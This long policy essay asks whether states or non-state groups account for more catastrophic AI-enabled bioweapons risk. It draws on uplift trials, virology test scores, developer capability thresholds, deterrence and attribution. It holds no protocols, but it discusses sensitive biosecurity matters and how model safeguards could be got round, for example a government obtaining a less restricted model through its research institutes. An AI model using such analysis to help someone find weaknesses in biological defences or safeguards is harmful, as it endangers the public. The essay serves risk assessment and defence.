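# Whether states or non-state groups dominate catastrophic AI-enabled misuse risk

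## The question and how an answer would be measured

Catastrophic AI-enabled misuse means people using AI systems to help them kill on a very large scale. Most writing on the subject concerns biological weapons, because a disease that spreads can kill far more people than its makers could reach directly. It usually divides the possible attackers into states and everyone else. States have laboratories, trained staff and money, but an enemy can retaliate against their cities and governments, and a pathogen they release abroad can spread back to their own people. A cult, a terrorist cell or an embittered scientist has far fewer resources and may not care about the consequences. The question is whether a few capable, cautious states or a great many weak non-state actors, some of whom want mass death, account for more of the danger once both can use AI.

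Analysts have focused on different actors. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) judged states unlikely to launch large-scale biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It saw more interest among non-state actors, who have tried such attacks with limited success. Bergen's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), written for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, is sceptical of the long record of alarm about terrorists with such weapons, but asks whether gene editing and AI could make real the threats that were once fanciful. It also recalls that before 9/11, key Bush administration officials worried so much about states such as Iraq that they mistakenly discounted al-Qaeda. Hersman and Nelson, writing in TIME, think AI companies have now overcorrected by fixating on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglecting states and terrorist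 groups.

The answer matters because states and non-state groups call for different defences, and a government that misjudges the balance between them could spend its money on the wrong one. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a report from the policy institute RAND that sorts would-be attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group up to a state whose science comes close to America's. According to RAND, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training but mostly won't stop a state programme, which other governments have to deter instead.

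### Who the actors are

A state programme is a weapons effort that a government runs or directs. A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government. Non-state actors vary enormously, so it helps to treat lone actors separately. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) defines a lone actor as one to five people who aim to cause harm and take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, though they may share such an organisation's ideology. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a lone actor under this definition. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to build biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s, had more than five members working on them, so it belongs with the organised groups, a category between lone actors and states.

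Righetti also grades attackers by their resources. The lowest tier is a few people educated to undergraduate level at most, with a basic home set-up and $10,000 to $1 million. The next tier has a similar number of people and the same budget, but they have relevant PhDs and perhaps access to a university laboratory. A group with up to tens of people with relevant PhDs might spend $1 million to $100 million. A world-class team with state-of-the-art facilities, probably backed by a state, might spend up to $10 billion.

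Spending alone doesn't distinguish states from non-state groups, though. Righetti cites estimates that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds, compared with $30 million for South Africa's biological programme, $80 million for Iraq's and $35 billion for the Soviet Union's. The classes differ in whose orders their members follow, and therefore in whom a victim could punish.

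Insiders and proxies are hard to classify as state or non-state. Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist suspected of the 2001 anthrax letters, counts as a lone actor in Righetti's scheme despite his career in a government laboratory, while a militia doing secret weapons work on a government's orders is really part of a state programme. How such cases are classified can depend on the definition used. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, notes that the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on long-run risks treated anyone "not directly officially affiliated" with a recognised government as non-state. Under that definition, the militia would probably have counted as non-state.

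AI developers mostly sort attackers by skill. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers. The policies use phrases such as "low and moderate skill actors" and "a non-subject matter expert", often without defining them. None of the phrases about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons names a government as the attacker, and the only mention of "state actors" is under cyberattacks. This gives some support to Hersman and Nelson's complaint, although companies do more than these policies describe. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might help "moderately-resourced state programs".

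Zhang proposes describing each attacker by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. That would make tests of AI models easier to compare. But it leaves out motive and allegiance, and the comparison between states and everyone else depends largely on those.

### What restrains attackers and what AI gives them

The comparison depends mostly on intent and capability. Intent is the probability that an actor tries to cause mass death in a given year, and capability is the probability that an actor who tries succeeds.

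Deterrence works by changing an attacker's intent. Deterrence by punishment does this by threatening retaliation, as when a government doesn't use a pathogen because it expects a missile strike in return. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, as when a group drops a plan because its target has vaccines ready and would detect the outbreak within days. Many of the measures used for denial also stop people who can't be deterred. A company that refuses to sell a dangerous DNA sequence obstructs the buyer, however determined the buyer is. This is why ideologically driven groups can be hard to deter but still fairly easy to disrupt, as RAND found, according to ScholarPeer's summary.

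Punishing an attacker depends on attribution, which means establishing whether an event was deliberate and who was responsible. Investigators might compare the genome of an outbreak strain with samples from a suspect laboratory. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) add that an investigation must rule out a natural outbreak or an accident before anyone can retaliate. They consider punishment and denial "increasingly insufficient" because capabilities that only state-sponsored programmes once had are spreading to new actors. They propose instead to improve detection, response and recovery, making adversaries less confident that an attack would succeed or spread. Much of that looks like a broader form of denial.

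AI affects misuse risk mainly by increasing an actor's capability, an effect called uplift. The cleanest way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI model, withhold it from others and compare the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a trial of this kind, in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the sort involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with both mid-2025 AI models and the internet, 5.2% finished all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial detected no uplift on that outcome.

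The result was very different in another study, cited in the evidence review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. Uplift therefore depends on the task and, presumably, on the person. A figure for novices can't simply be applied to a state laboratory, whose staff already know how to do the work and might gain from AI differently, or hardly at all.

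### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Studies use very different thresholds of harm. The 2022 tournament had separate questions on biological weapons that kill at least 1,000 people and at least 100,000. Another question covered a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 80 million people. The tournament also covered the death of at least 10% of humanity, which the organisers called a catastrophe, and extinction, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

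Other work adds more thresholds. Righetti's threshold for an epidemic is 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about outbreaks with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. RAND's report covers only events at least about ten times the scale of COVID-19. The highest of these thresholds is several million times the lowest.

The ranking of actors can change as the death toll rises, partly because larger attacks are harder to carry out. An agent that doesn't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, might kill thousands if someone dispersed it well, but killing 1% of humanity almost certainly takes something contagious, and the weakest attackers may never manage that. This makes states the likelier source of larger events, but blowback, meaning harm to the attacker's own people or forces, has the opposite effect. A government might think it could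 confine an outbreak that kills a few thousand people to enemy soil, but it couldn't plausibly expect to survive human extinction. Deliberate use by a state therefore makes little sense at the very top of the scale, where the remaining risk comes mostly from accidents, miscalculation in war and the rare person who wants everyone dead.

States could therefore account for less of the risk than non-state groups at a threshold of 1,000 deaths, more at some higher threshold, and less again near extinction. This is an empirical question, but the threshold did affect the tournament's forecasts. Its superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy on earlier, mostly short-range questions, expected as many attacks from states as from non-state actors at 1,000 deaths, but several times as many from states at 100,000.

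There are few historical cases to check these claims against. Williams counts one case in the twentieth century of a state killing at least 1,000 people with biological weapons, Japan's use of them against China in the Second World War, and no suspected case of a non-state actor doing so. Neither kind of actor is known to have killed 100,000 people this way, so every claim about the higher thresholds is an extrapolation.

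It is also unclear which events should count as attacks. Parry and colleagues asked about "human-caused" outbreaks, which include laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. A leak from a weapons laboratory belongs in the state's share of the risk, because it could not have happened without the government's programme. A leak from a civilian vaccine laboratory belongs in neither the state nor the non-state share, but the same estimate includes it. The cause of an outbreak will not always be clear, even afterwards. For its questions on laboratory escapes, the tournament allowed fractional counts, so an outbreak that a panel of experts gave a 30% chance of having started in a laboratory would count as 0.3 of an event. If an AI system released a pathogen on its own, nobody would have misused it, but Williams suggests that some of the tournament's biology experts may have had that scenario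 in mind when they gave high overall estimates.

### What "dominates" can mean

Even if everyone agreed on a threshold, a class of actor could dominate in at least three ways. It could be the likelier source of an event. It could account for more of the expected deaths, which are the sum of each possible event's probability multiplied by its death toll. Or it could account for more of the risk that AI adds, which is the difference between expected deaths with AI and without it. All three measures apply to the whole class, so although one state may be far more dangerous than one lone actor, lone actors could still dominate because there are so many more of them.

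An invented example shows how the measures come apart. None of these numbers is an estimate of anything.

| | Non-state actors | States |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack in a year, without AI | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of an attack in a year, with AI | 4% | 0.12% |
| Deaths if an attack happens | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, without AI | 200 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, with AI | 800 | 2,400 |
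| Expected deaths a year that AI adds | 600 | 400 |

With AI, non-state actors in this world are over thirty times more likely than states to be responsible for an attack, but states still account for three-quarters of the expected deaths. AI has added more expected deaths from non-state attacks than from state attacks, because it quadrupled the chance of a non-state attack and barely changed the chance of a state one. Two analysts who agree on every number in the table could therefore give opposite answers about who dominates, depending on which measure they use.

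The result is also sensitive to the assumptions. If only attacks that kill at least 100,000 people are counted, non-state actors drop out of the comparison altogether. But if AI makes their attacks deadlier as well as more frequent, so that each one kills 100,000 people, the expected deaths they cause rise to 4,000 a year and they lead on every measure.

Which measure to use depends on who is asking. A company deciding whether to release a model has reason to look at added risk, since the rest of the danger exists whatever it does. A health ministry deciding how many masks to store needs an estimate of total expected deaths and has little need to know how many of them AI would cause. Added risk is probably the hardest to measure because it requires an agreed picture of the world without the model, and Zhang points out that such baselines are often difficult to establish. One approach is to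 ask the same people for two estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked biology and biosecurity experts for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, first as things stood and then assuming AI had gained certain capabilities. The survey's headline figures don't separate states from non-state groups.

Righetti's calculation shows both the use of the added-risk measure and its limits. He estimates that epidemics started by lone actors would cause about 2,000 expected deaths a year without advanced AI help, although the actual number would be zero in almost every year. If future AI could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody took further precautions, his estimate rises by 12,000 to 14,000. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to make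 a difference. That is a good reason to study them, but it means he picked a group for which the added risk was likely to be large. He leaves state programmes to a separate analysis, so this calculation gives no figure for states to compare with the 14,000.

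## How far state capability exceeds that of small groups, and what AI changes

A government that wants a biological weapon can hire scientists who already work with dangerous pathogens, build them secure laboratories and keep paying them through years of failure. It can disguise the site as a vaccine institute, and its own police won't raid it. A small group has to rely on the few people it trusts, neighbours or suppliers might notice what it is doing, and its money may run out before anything works.

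Money is the easiest of these advantages to measure. The budgets Righetti cites, with the United States added, show how widely states differ.

| Programme | Estimated spending | Relative to Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | $35 billion | about 580 times |
| United States | $700 million | about 12 times |
| Iraq | $80 million | 1.3 times |
| Aum Shinrikyo | $60 million | 1 |
| South Africa | $30 million | half |

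The range is so wide that "state capability" means little without naming the state. The comparison is also rough, because Aum's figure covers more than biological weapons and is adjusted for inflation, while Righetti doesn't mention adjusting the states' figures. Aum was also exceptionally rich for a non-state group, with a net worth between $0.5 billion and $2 billion. Al-Qaeda, according to estimates Righetti cites, had an income of about $30 million a year and spent $900,000 on the 9/11 attacks.

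Spending is also a poor guide to results. Aum's biological attacks failed despite its budget. A budget leaves out what a state weapons programme doesn't have to pay for, such as the universities that trained its microbiologists, so it can understate a state's advantage. It can overstate the advantage too, because a large military programme pays for factories and delivery systems that someone trying to start an epidemic might not need. And it doesn't show whether the staff could do the work.

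### Hands-on skill

Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up by practising beside someone who already has it. A written protocol may omit details its author thought too obvious to mention, and even a complete one often needs adjusting in a new laboratory. When an experiment fails, someone has to work out why, change something and wait to see whether it helped. A state laboratory probably employs someone who has seen the problem before, whereas a lone actor can't easily ask anyone for help without explaining what the work is for.

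People disagree about how hard these skills are to acquire. Righetti considers them hard but not impossible for a science graduate to learn, and notes that the World Health Organization and the weapons scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley differ on the question. He assumes that, given a laboratory, about 20% of people with PhDs in laboratory biology could build a virus, compared with 1% of people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and 0.1% of the other people he counts. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but they illustrate what a state gains by recruiting. It can hire from the 20% and have them train its other staff, while a cell of five friends has only the skills its members already have.

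### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

AI could affect this gap in two ways. It could raise the floor, so that more people can do what experts already do, or raise the ceiling, so that experts can do things nobody can do now.

AI that makes less skilled people more capable favours lone actors and small groups, since states can already hire experts. Righetti's scenario for an AI laboratory coach shows how uneven the effect might be. In his scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates able to build a virus rises from 1% to 11%, while the share of laboratory biology PhDs able to do so only doubles, from 20% to 40%. The number of people who could engineer a virus would then rise from about 89,000 to about 981,000. The jump among graduates is assumed, and no one has observed it, but the scenario shows why people who worry about lone actors care so much about tests on novices.

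A higher ceiling mostly favours states, because a new design on a computer has to be made and tested before anyone knows whether it works, and that takes facilities, staff and time. Righetti leaves out the effect of a higher ceiling because he is studying poorly resourced attackers, and says his figures may therefore be a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

There is also a wide range of capability between the weakest actors and the strongest. AI might save an expert time on familiar work, or stand in for a specialist the team lacks. States would benefit from that, but they can usually hire the missing specialist. An organised group with a few competent scientists and serious gaps in its expertise can't, so it could gain more, at least in proportion to what it could do before.

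### The trial with novices

The best evidence on whether AI has made novices more capable is still the Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial found no significant difference in how many novices finished the core tasks with and without AI. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

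The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. People in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

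Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 with the internet alone completed all three. With so few successes, the comparison is close to uninformative. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's relative success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and the experts and superforecasters they surveyed were also too optimistic. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

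AI looked more useful on measures that gave credit for partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the results in an analysis devised after seeing the data, which suggested that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI most likely helped a little. A doubling is still possible, but a very large effect is improbable.

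The effect was small partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no better at ordering the right things. Heavy AI users did no better at growing cells than light users. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if the difficulty lies in techniques that are easier to copy from a video than to learn from a description.

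### What virology tests measure

The models in that trial are more than a year old, and most of the newer evidence comes from written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio uses to assess new models. It has 322 questions about laboratory problems, some with images. Each lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

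In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any of the human experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship model in June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, includes a SecureBio score of 57.8%, the highest SecureBio had recorded. Anthropic ran the test itself and reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Not all the testers treated refusals the same way, so a difference of a point or two isn't meaningful, but all of these models scored far higher than a typical virologist.

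The scores don't show that a novice with one of these models could do a virologist's job. Whoever wrote a test question had already noticed what went wrong, picked out the relevant details and described them in technical language. A novice at the bench may not notice that anything is wrong until days later. Hong and colleagues suggest that their trial found so little partly because beginners may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a bad answer. The test also doesn't cover steady hands, patience, money, access to materials or the ability to keep a project secret for months.

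Even on written tests, the results depend on the format. GPT-6 Astra scored 41% when OpenAI had it explain in its own words how to fix errors in published laboratory procedures, or 45% if refusals count as correct. The 80th-percentile score for PhD scientists was 54%. Astra beat the expert scores on OpenAI's three other tests of practical knowledge, though on one of them only when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI thinks two of those tests may be saturated, which would mean they no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

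### What AI does for people who are already trained

There is less evidence on how much AI helps trained scientists, who matter most to a state programme, than on how much it helps novices, and it is largely expert opinion. It suggests that AI gives the scientists more useful help.

Three of SecureBio's PhD scientists questioned early versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in total. The model tended to discuss dangerous topics in general terms and leave out practical detail. SecureBio thought this probably limited the help a novice could get, but that an experienced person might still benefit from general direction and from learning where the research bottlenecks were. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found meaningful help for experts, although people still had to make up for the model's lapses in judgement.

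Anthropic asked outside and in-house specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, defined as help that "saves expert meaningful time; fills gaps in adjacent domains". The chemists disagreed, and one gave it a 0. None of the specialists rated it equal to a world-leading expert. A group of Anthropic's science fellows tried a similar exercise, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the practical parts. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while those who didn't carried them forward. If that pattern is general, AI adds to expertise more than it replaces it, which would favor states because they have the most expertise.

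One of Anthropic's exercises suggests that AI can fill gaps in a team's expertise. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist and someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

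This was a small exercise. No team worked without AI, every participant had a PhD or a partner with one, and nobody had to make the plan work in a laboratory. Even so, of the results here, it gives the most reason to doubt that states' advantage over organised groups is secure. A state's laboratories are valuable partly because different specialists work in the same building. If a generalist can get much of the same help from a model, a group with two or three competent biologists loses less by being small. The exercise gives much less reason to think that an attacker with no training would benefit in the same way.

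At least one AI developer has already become concerned about how trained people use its models. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, September 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that "could support" weapons development. That wording does not show that anyone was trying to build a weapon.

Evidence that AI has raised the ceiling on capability is mixed. Anthropic found that, in designing RNA sequences from a small set of measurements, Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market for the field. OpenAI reports that a version of Astra without its usual refusals could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, reaching 83% of the original performance. But neither task is equivalent to running a research programme. Anthropic's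 reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, kept returning to the same design and gave over-optimistic plans until someone objected. Astra fell short of OpenAI's warning level on all four of the company's current tests of novel biological design. On a test of predicting whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus will assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600, no better than the previous model.

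These tests could be underestimating the models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the human participants in the RNA task had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model. It also criticizes Anthropic for having added no automated tests for novel weapons since May 2026. Even if the models are more capable than their published scores suggest, using that extra capability would still require a well-equipped laboratory.

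### Is physical work still the bottleneck?

This evidence gives considerable support to sceptics, who argue that AI has become very good at a part of the work that was never the main obstacle, and that the gap between states and small groups is about as wide as before. Novices in the trial mostly failed, even though they had some of the best AI of 2025, a working laboratory, materials on the shelf and no need to hide. A real attacker would also have to find the materials, set up the laboratory and join the steps into one project, none of which the trial tested. Hong and colleagues had also simplified some of the tasks. Most of the evidence for larger effects consists of question-and-answer tests, plans on paper and the opinions of small panels, and AI companies carried out or commissioned much of it.

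That is a fair reading of what AI did for novices in mid-2025, but the trial supports little beyond that. It was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate. Real attackers aren't limited to eight weeks of four-hour sessions, and Hong and colleagues point out that people who get further through a procedure may be more likely to finish it eventually. Models have also improved since then, although virology scores don't show how much of that improvement would carry over to laboratory work.

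Five of the 76 people without AI finished the core tasks, despite having almost no experience and no teacher. The skills are evidently within reach of some beginners, at least in a simplified form and with someone else paying for the laboratory. This undermines the idea that tacit knowledge alone will keep amateurs out, but it also suggests that access to equipment and materials matters a great deal, and a chatbot can't supply those.

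Automation might eventually reduce the need for manual skill. In one of SecureBio's tests, a model has to write the code that makes a laboratory robot carry out a procedure, and GPT-5.5 did better than the median human expert on the set of tasks that includes this test. But robots cost money and need maintenance, so automation would probably first benefit attackers who already had good laboratories, and it could widen the gap between states and small groups before narrowing it.

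The sceptical case is weakest for trained people, because none of these studies measured how much AI helps experienced biologists at the bench. They can already do the physical work and can catch many of the model's errors, so neither of the main explanations for the novices' failure applies to them. This omission seriously limits any comparison of attackers, because state programmes employ many experienced biologists and the most dangerous lone actors may well be experienced biologists too.

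### The attackers in developers' thresholds

AI companies set capability thresholds that determine how strong a model's safeguards must be. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two for biological and chemical weapons.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people |
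| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them | The model lets a well-resourced team develop a new weapon without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need |

The lower thresholds concern the floor and the upper ones concern the ceiling. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as having crossed only the lower threshold, and Anthropic does the same for Mythos 5.1. Both companies treat the lower threshold as crossed as a precaution. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that its model has crossed it, and OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its assessment.

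Like the policies that Zhang collected, these thresholds don't mention governments, although a state programme is the obvious example of a well-resourced team. Anthropic's upper threshold describes an attacker with plenty of money but no world-leading specialist. A large programme that already employs such specialists would gain less from a model that crossed the threshold than a smaller state or a wealthy non-state group would. A breakthrough that people would describe as raising the ceiling could therefore let weaker programmes catch up with the strongest ones.

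The thresholds also don't cover a trained team that uses AI to make a known agent more quickly, because its members aren't novices and the threat isn't new. Such a team could belong to a government reviving an old programme or to a group like Aum with better scientists. Safeguards meant for novices should still hinder the team, since they apply to every ordinary user, but neither company's thresholds measure how much time AI would save it.

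Anthropic is more direct about states in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August 2026. The paper cites an American threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological programmes, and warns that frontier AI could speed them up. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the model before 5.1, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, and found the decision about the upper threshold much less clear than for earlier models.

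Safeguards also restrict some attackers more than others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A lone novice would have trouble passing as such an organisation, but a government has real research institutes that could apply. If Anthropic turned them down, the government might be able to train its own model.

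## Why deterrence may hold states back

A government that can build a biological weapon still needs a reason to use it. The gain has to outweigh the risks of retaliation and blowback, and an inequality sets out the choice. Using the weapon pays only if

B > pR + K

where B is the gain from the attack, p is the chance that someone identifies the government as the attacker and then punishes it, R is the cost of that punishment, and K is the cost of blowback.

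Suppose the attack would gain the government 10 units of whatever it values, and the government would lose 100 units if punished and 2 from blowback in any case. If p is the chance of punishment, the attack is worthwhile only if 10 is greater than 100p + 2, so p must be below 8%. Even a small chance of punishment would deter the government, because it would lose so much more from punishment than it could gain from the attack. These figures are invented, and others would give very different thresholds.

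| Attacker | B | R | K | When the attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government considering a limited covert attack | 10 | 100 | 2 | p below 8% |
| The same government, facing a target with better defences | 5 | 100 | 2 | p below 3% |
| Leaders who expect to lose power whatever they do | 10 | 10 | 2 | p below 80% |
| A government whose weapon is extremely contagious | 10 | 100 | 50 | Never |
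| An attacker with nothing to lose | 10 | 0 | 0 | Always |

An attacker with nothing to lose fears no punishment, so even certain identification (p = 1) would not deter them. Some attackers want credit and would welcome identification, and someone who wanted to kill everyone would count blowback as a benefit. However many terrorists think this way, the threat of retaliation does not protect against those who do.

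Real governments don't reason this neatly. Gregory Lewis, who used to lead a biosecurity team at Oxford, points out in an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) that states misjudge situations and that their policies can emerge from bargaining between factions. He thinks personalist dictatorships may be both more willing to defy international law and worse at judging the consequences, and that the secrecy around a weapons programme makes bad decisions even more likely.

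Deterrence also depends on a government's own estimate of p, which may be far from the true value. A country with excellent investigators gains no deterrence from them if nobody abroad knows they exist, and it may gain some by pretending to have abilities it lacks.

### Tracing an attack to a government

Before anyone can punish a covert attack, investigators have to show that the outbreak was deliberate, find out where the agent came from and establish who ordered its release. Their evidence then has to persuade a government or court that can act on it. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, p would be about 6%, and the covert attack in the table would barely be worthwhile for the attacker. At 60% a step, p would be 13% and the attack would no longer be worthwhile. Small improvements at every step can therefore change whether an attack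 is worthwhile, though a victim with a strong army might retaliate before all four are complete.

It is hard to tell an attack from a natural outbreak or an accident because all three can begin with a few people falling ill. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that investigators need early samples, a clear record of how the disease emerged and spread, and reference data for comparison. Signs of engineering would raise suspicion, as would an unusual pattern of illness among people, animals and plants. But samples and records are often missing. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19 more than six years after it appeared, and according to the Belfer team, it took nearly twenty years to attribute the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk to an accident at a Soviet weapons plant.

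No international body is well placed to investigate a suspected biological attack. The UN Secretary-General can send a mission to investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, but only if a member state asks, and no Secretary-General has ever sent one for a biological event. The World Health Organization would usually respond first. In another essay from the collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane say it is unclear how far it would go in investigating a suspected attack.

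AI could help detect a biological attack by picking out unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage, but only if samples are routinely collected. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion in state and local public health funding, including money for disease monitoring, although a court has ordered it to reinstate some of it. AI could also help an attacker delay detection. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe a scenario in which a state uses biological design tools to make a respiratory pathogen whose serious effects appear only months after its release. They consider this demanding but within reach of a well-funded programme. By the time anyone investigated, the release would be hard to trace.

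If someone engineered the agent, its genome may help identify who made it. Laboratories differ in the DNA parts they prefer and in how they join them, and machine-learning systems can learn these differences from published sequences. In a 2020 contest, one system identified the right laboratory for 81.9% of a set of engineered plasmids, small loops of DNA that biologists routinely use. A secret weapons laboratory would be much harder to identify, because these systems can recognise only the laboratories in their training data, and those that handle dangerous pathogens are mostly absent from public collections. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that the datasets would have to be ten to a hundred times larger to cover them. An unmodified natural strain would show no signs of engineering, though investigators might still match it to a stored sample.

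An American intelligence research programme called FELIX has shown that this kind of tracing can work, but the government hasn't made it a permanent service. Attackers may also learn to avoid being traced. Nobody yet knows whether AI could disguise a laboratory's habits, or whether investigators could trace an agent that AI had designed from scratch. If many laboratories relied on the same design tool, their work might also look alike.

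A match to a foreign government's laboratory doesn't show who was responsible for an attack. It could mean a state attack, a theft or the work of a rogue employee, as the FBI concluded about Ivins after investigating the anthrax letters for seven years. It could also be a deception like the one Lewis describes, in which a state attacks one rival and makes another look responsible, hoping to start a war between them.

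Evidence about the sponsor would probably have to come from intercepted messages, defectors or purchase records. AI could help analysts search this evidence and combine it with the genetic data, but the United States has no system that can do this quickly across its health, police and intelligence agencies. Their needs also conflict when samples are scarce, because the police need to preserve them as evidence and doctors need to share them to save lives. An attacker could also use AI to forge documents or flood public debate with rival explanations.

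Even correctly identifying the attacker may not lead to punishment. Lewis notes that the United States could retaliate once it was convinced, without having to publish its evidence. A weaker country would need evidence it could share to persuade allies, an international court or the public.

The accused government would try to avoid being held responsible. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, formerly of the US National Defense University, draws on a 1961 article by the arms control official Fred Iklé to list its options. It can obstruct inspectors, accuse the victim of fabricating the evidence or claim that the other side broke the rules first. An ally on the UN Security Council can veto any action, as Russia repeatedly did for Syria after chemical attacks on civilians. The victim may not want to go public, because doing so could expose weaknesses in its defences or push it towards a war it wants to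 avoid.

Most countries haven't said how they would respond to a biological attack, so a would-be attacker has to guess R as well as p. Responses to recent chemical attacks suggest that the penalty can be mild. At least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the nerve-agent poisonings in Salisbury, and Germany, France and Sweden have filed cases against members of the Assad government. A biological attack that killed thousands would presumably bring a much harsher response, but there is no recent example. AI can help least with this last step, where the obstacles are mostly political. It could even make matters worse if the crucial evidence came from a machine-learning system that few people could check and a hostile government could easily dismiss.

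Lewis estimates that effective attribution would reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by 10% to 25%. He guesses that about half of the motive for seeking these weapons is the prospect of using them covertly, and that attribution could remove at most half of that. Attribution would not deter a government that means to use the weapon openly, which is why he expects better intelligence on hidden programmes to achieve more. His figures are speculative, but his reasoning gives some reason to doubt that forensic science alone will deter states.

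Imperfect attribution can still help deter attacks. An attacker who has to disguise a weapon's origin may have to settle for a less effective weapon. The attacker also can't be sure that the disguise will defeat attribution methods the target has kept secret or that scientists invent ten years later. Lewis calls the effect of these obstacles "deterrence by difficulty".

### The record since 1915

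States have shown a good deal of restraint. W. Seth Carus counted 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons between 1915 and 2015. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection's summary of his study, 23 of them had a programme or probably did, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Most of the 23 had abandoned their programmes by the time they joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1975.

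By this count, about two-fifths of the suspicions were wrong, and such mistakes can be dangerous. The United States started its own biological weapons programme during the Second World War partly because it feared that Germany would use such weapons. But Hitler had banned them, and Germany never produced any.

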